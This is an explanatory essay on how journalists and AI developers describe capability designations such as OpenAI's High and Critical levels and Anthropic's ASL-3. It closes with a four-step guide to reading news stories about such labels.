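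In February 2026 Nolan reported in Fortune the Midas Project's claim that OpenAI had broken California's SB 53 with GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune changed the headline the same day to make clear that OpenAI disputed the claim, and moved the company's denial higher in the story. The changes were useful because a reader who saw only "OpenAI" and "violated" could have assumed that a court or regulator had ruled on the claim.

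The Midas Project had a good argument based on the text of OpenAI's framework, but it is a watchdog group and cannot decide whether a company broke the law. The attorney general's refusal to confirm or deny an investigation was not evidence for or against OpenAI, since agencies often respond this way whether or not they are investigating. The lack of a ruling since then does not clear the company.

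### How developers make misreading easier

Many of these mistakes come from the levels' names. "High" and "Critical" describe what a model can do, not how much risk remains after safeguards. OpenAI could therefore call Astra's hacking ability Critical and still claim that its safeguards had sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. But in ordinary English, a critical risk sounds like an emergency. Even The Decoder, which correctly reported that the designation of GPT-5.3-Codex was precautionary, called it a "risk rating".

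Press descriptions of Anthropic's levels also varied. RTTNews called ASL-3 the company's "highest-tier" protocol, while Axios described it as the third level of four. Both descriptions were defensible, since ASL-3 was the strictest level Anthropic had put into use and ASL-4 was still largely undefined in public. The uncertainty that mattered was whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3, but Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic had not ruled out that the model "could meet the ASL-2 threshold". Read generously, this correctly means that the baseline safeguards might turn out to be enough.

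OpenAI also stated its decision and its doubt about ChatGPT agent in separate sentences, so a journalist could quote one without the other. Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) reported that OpenAI was treating the model as High because it could potentially "meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm". In the system card, those words come from a sentence saying that OpenAI has no definitive evidence of this. Semafor's "potentially" kept some of the doubt, but its readers could not tell that OpenAI had expressed that doubt in the sentence being quoted.

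Companies themselves leave out qualifications when they summarise, as Sam Altman did when he announced that GPT-5.3-Codex "hits 'high'". OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra lists the seven "most important things to know" about the launch, including the Critical designation in cybersecurity but not the precautionary High designation in biology.

All this is better evidence of what journalists and companies wrote than of what readers understood. One commenter on *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* was "slightly confused" about the difference between a model that had reached ASL-3 and one that Anthropic was treating as if it had. The difference mattered to the commenter because Anthropic had made a promise about what it would do by the time it reached ASL-3. Neither Anthropic's announcement about Opus 4 nor OpenAI's posts about Astra cite a study or survey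 of how people understand these labels, so it is unclear how common such confusion is. A company could find out cheaply by showing people its announcement and asking them whether the model had crossed the threshold.

### Whether a designation is advertising

Some critics regard designations as marketing. A company that warns its model may be dangerous also tells customers and investors that the model is powerful, and Goldman's headline about GPT-5.3-Codex contained both messages. Warnings can also lead to rules that are harder for smaller or cheaper rivals to meet.

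Max von Thun, director of Open Markets Institute Europe, described the commercial motive in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* in November 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic are spending enormous sums while cheaper models, many of them Chinese, catch up. The article cites a Mozilla estimate that openly available models were only about four months behind the leading closed American ones. Von Thun said the American companies "don't have huge moats" and warned against letting them "form a safety cartel". Kristy Loke of King's College London found it suspicious that they were calling for a slower pace just as Chinese rivals were undercutting their prices.

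Neither Von Thun nor Loke accused the companies of inventing the danger. Von Thun thought many of the companies' views on safety were "very genuinely held", and Loke thought the companies had both safety concerns and commercial worries. Both were discussing regulation and calls for a slowdown, and the argument is weaker for designations. A company's label for its own model puts no duties on its rivals, so the motive would have to be publicity.

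Designations also have drawbacks for the company that develops the model. OpenAI delayed full access to GPT-5.3-Codex for developers who wanted to build it into their own software. For Astra, it delayed parts of development and the release, and OpenAI reports that it monitors all external use in which the model has tools, "with significant compute cost". Axios noted that the safeguards could stop long tasks unrelated to hacking, which makes a product meant to work for hours on its own less appealing. While Anthropic was finalising its safeguards for Opus 4, Kaplan told Perrigo, "We really don't want to impact customers."

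These losses are real, but OpenAI did not put a figure on the delay or the computing power, and publicity could be worth more than both. Some of the losses also had other causes. For example, OpenAI paused training partly because of the attack on Hugging Face. The $10 million in credits it offered to developers working on cyber defence with GPT-5.3-Codex could serve a commercial purpose as well, since they also bring in customers.

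A company's behavior after a designation stops being news can help distinguish caution from publicity. A company that only wanted attention would have little reason to keep paying for the safeguards. OpenAI has continued to treat its newer models as High in biology, and the introduction to the GPT-5.3-Codex card covers this in a single sentence that was unlikely to make headlines. This is some evidence of caution, although a company might also keep safeguards because removing them would look bad.

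A designation would be better evidence of real concern if it clearly hurt the company, such as by delaying a launch while a rival took its customers. It would also help if a company lifted a designation after further tests and admitted that the model was less capable than it had feared, since a company that wanted to look powerful would avoid saying so. Outside tests can show whether a company exaggerated. Irregular's mixed results for Astra suggest that OpenAI had reason to be worried but may have overstated the ability.

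Even if a company's motive for a designation were clear, it would not establish whether the designation is correct, because companies can profit from true warnings and sincerely give mistaken ones.

### A short reading procedure

Readers of a news story about a designation can avoid most of these mistakes by finding the developer's own wording and checking four things.

1. Find the verb. "Reached" or "meets" reports a determination. "Treated as" reports a decision about safeguards, and "cannot rule out" reports a doubt. One model can have several verbs: in September 2026, OpenAI wrote that Astra "meets" Critical in cybersecurity and that it "precautionarily treated" the model as High in biology.
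2. Find the domain. A designation for biological weapons says nothing about hacking, blackmail or how reliable the model is at ordinary work.
3. Find the group of attackers. For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic was worried about people with basic technical training, and it had ruled out the level that concerned state weapons programmes. Astra's Critical designation concerns attacks that the model could carry out without step-by-step human help, so OpenAI had to guard against the model as well as its users.
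4. Find the safeguards, and check what they are meant to stop and which version of the model has them. OpenAI's tests of Astra's hacking ability used a version with fewer restrictions than the one most customers can use.
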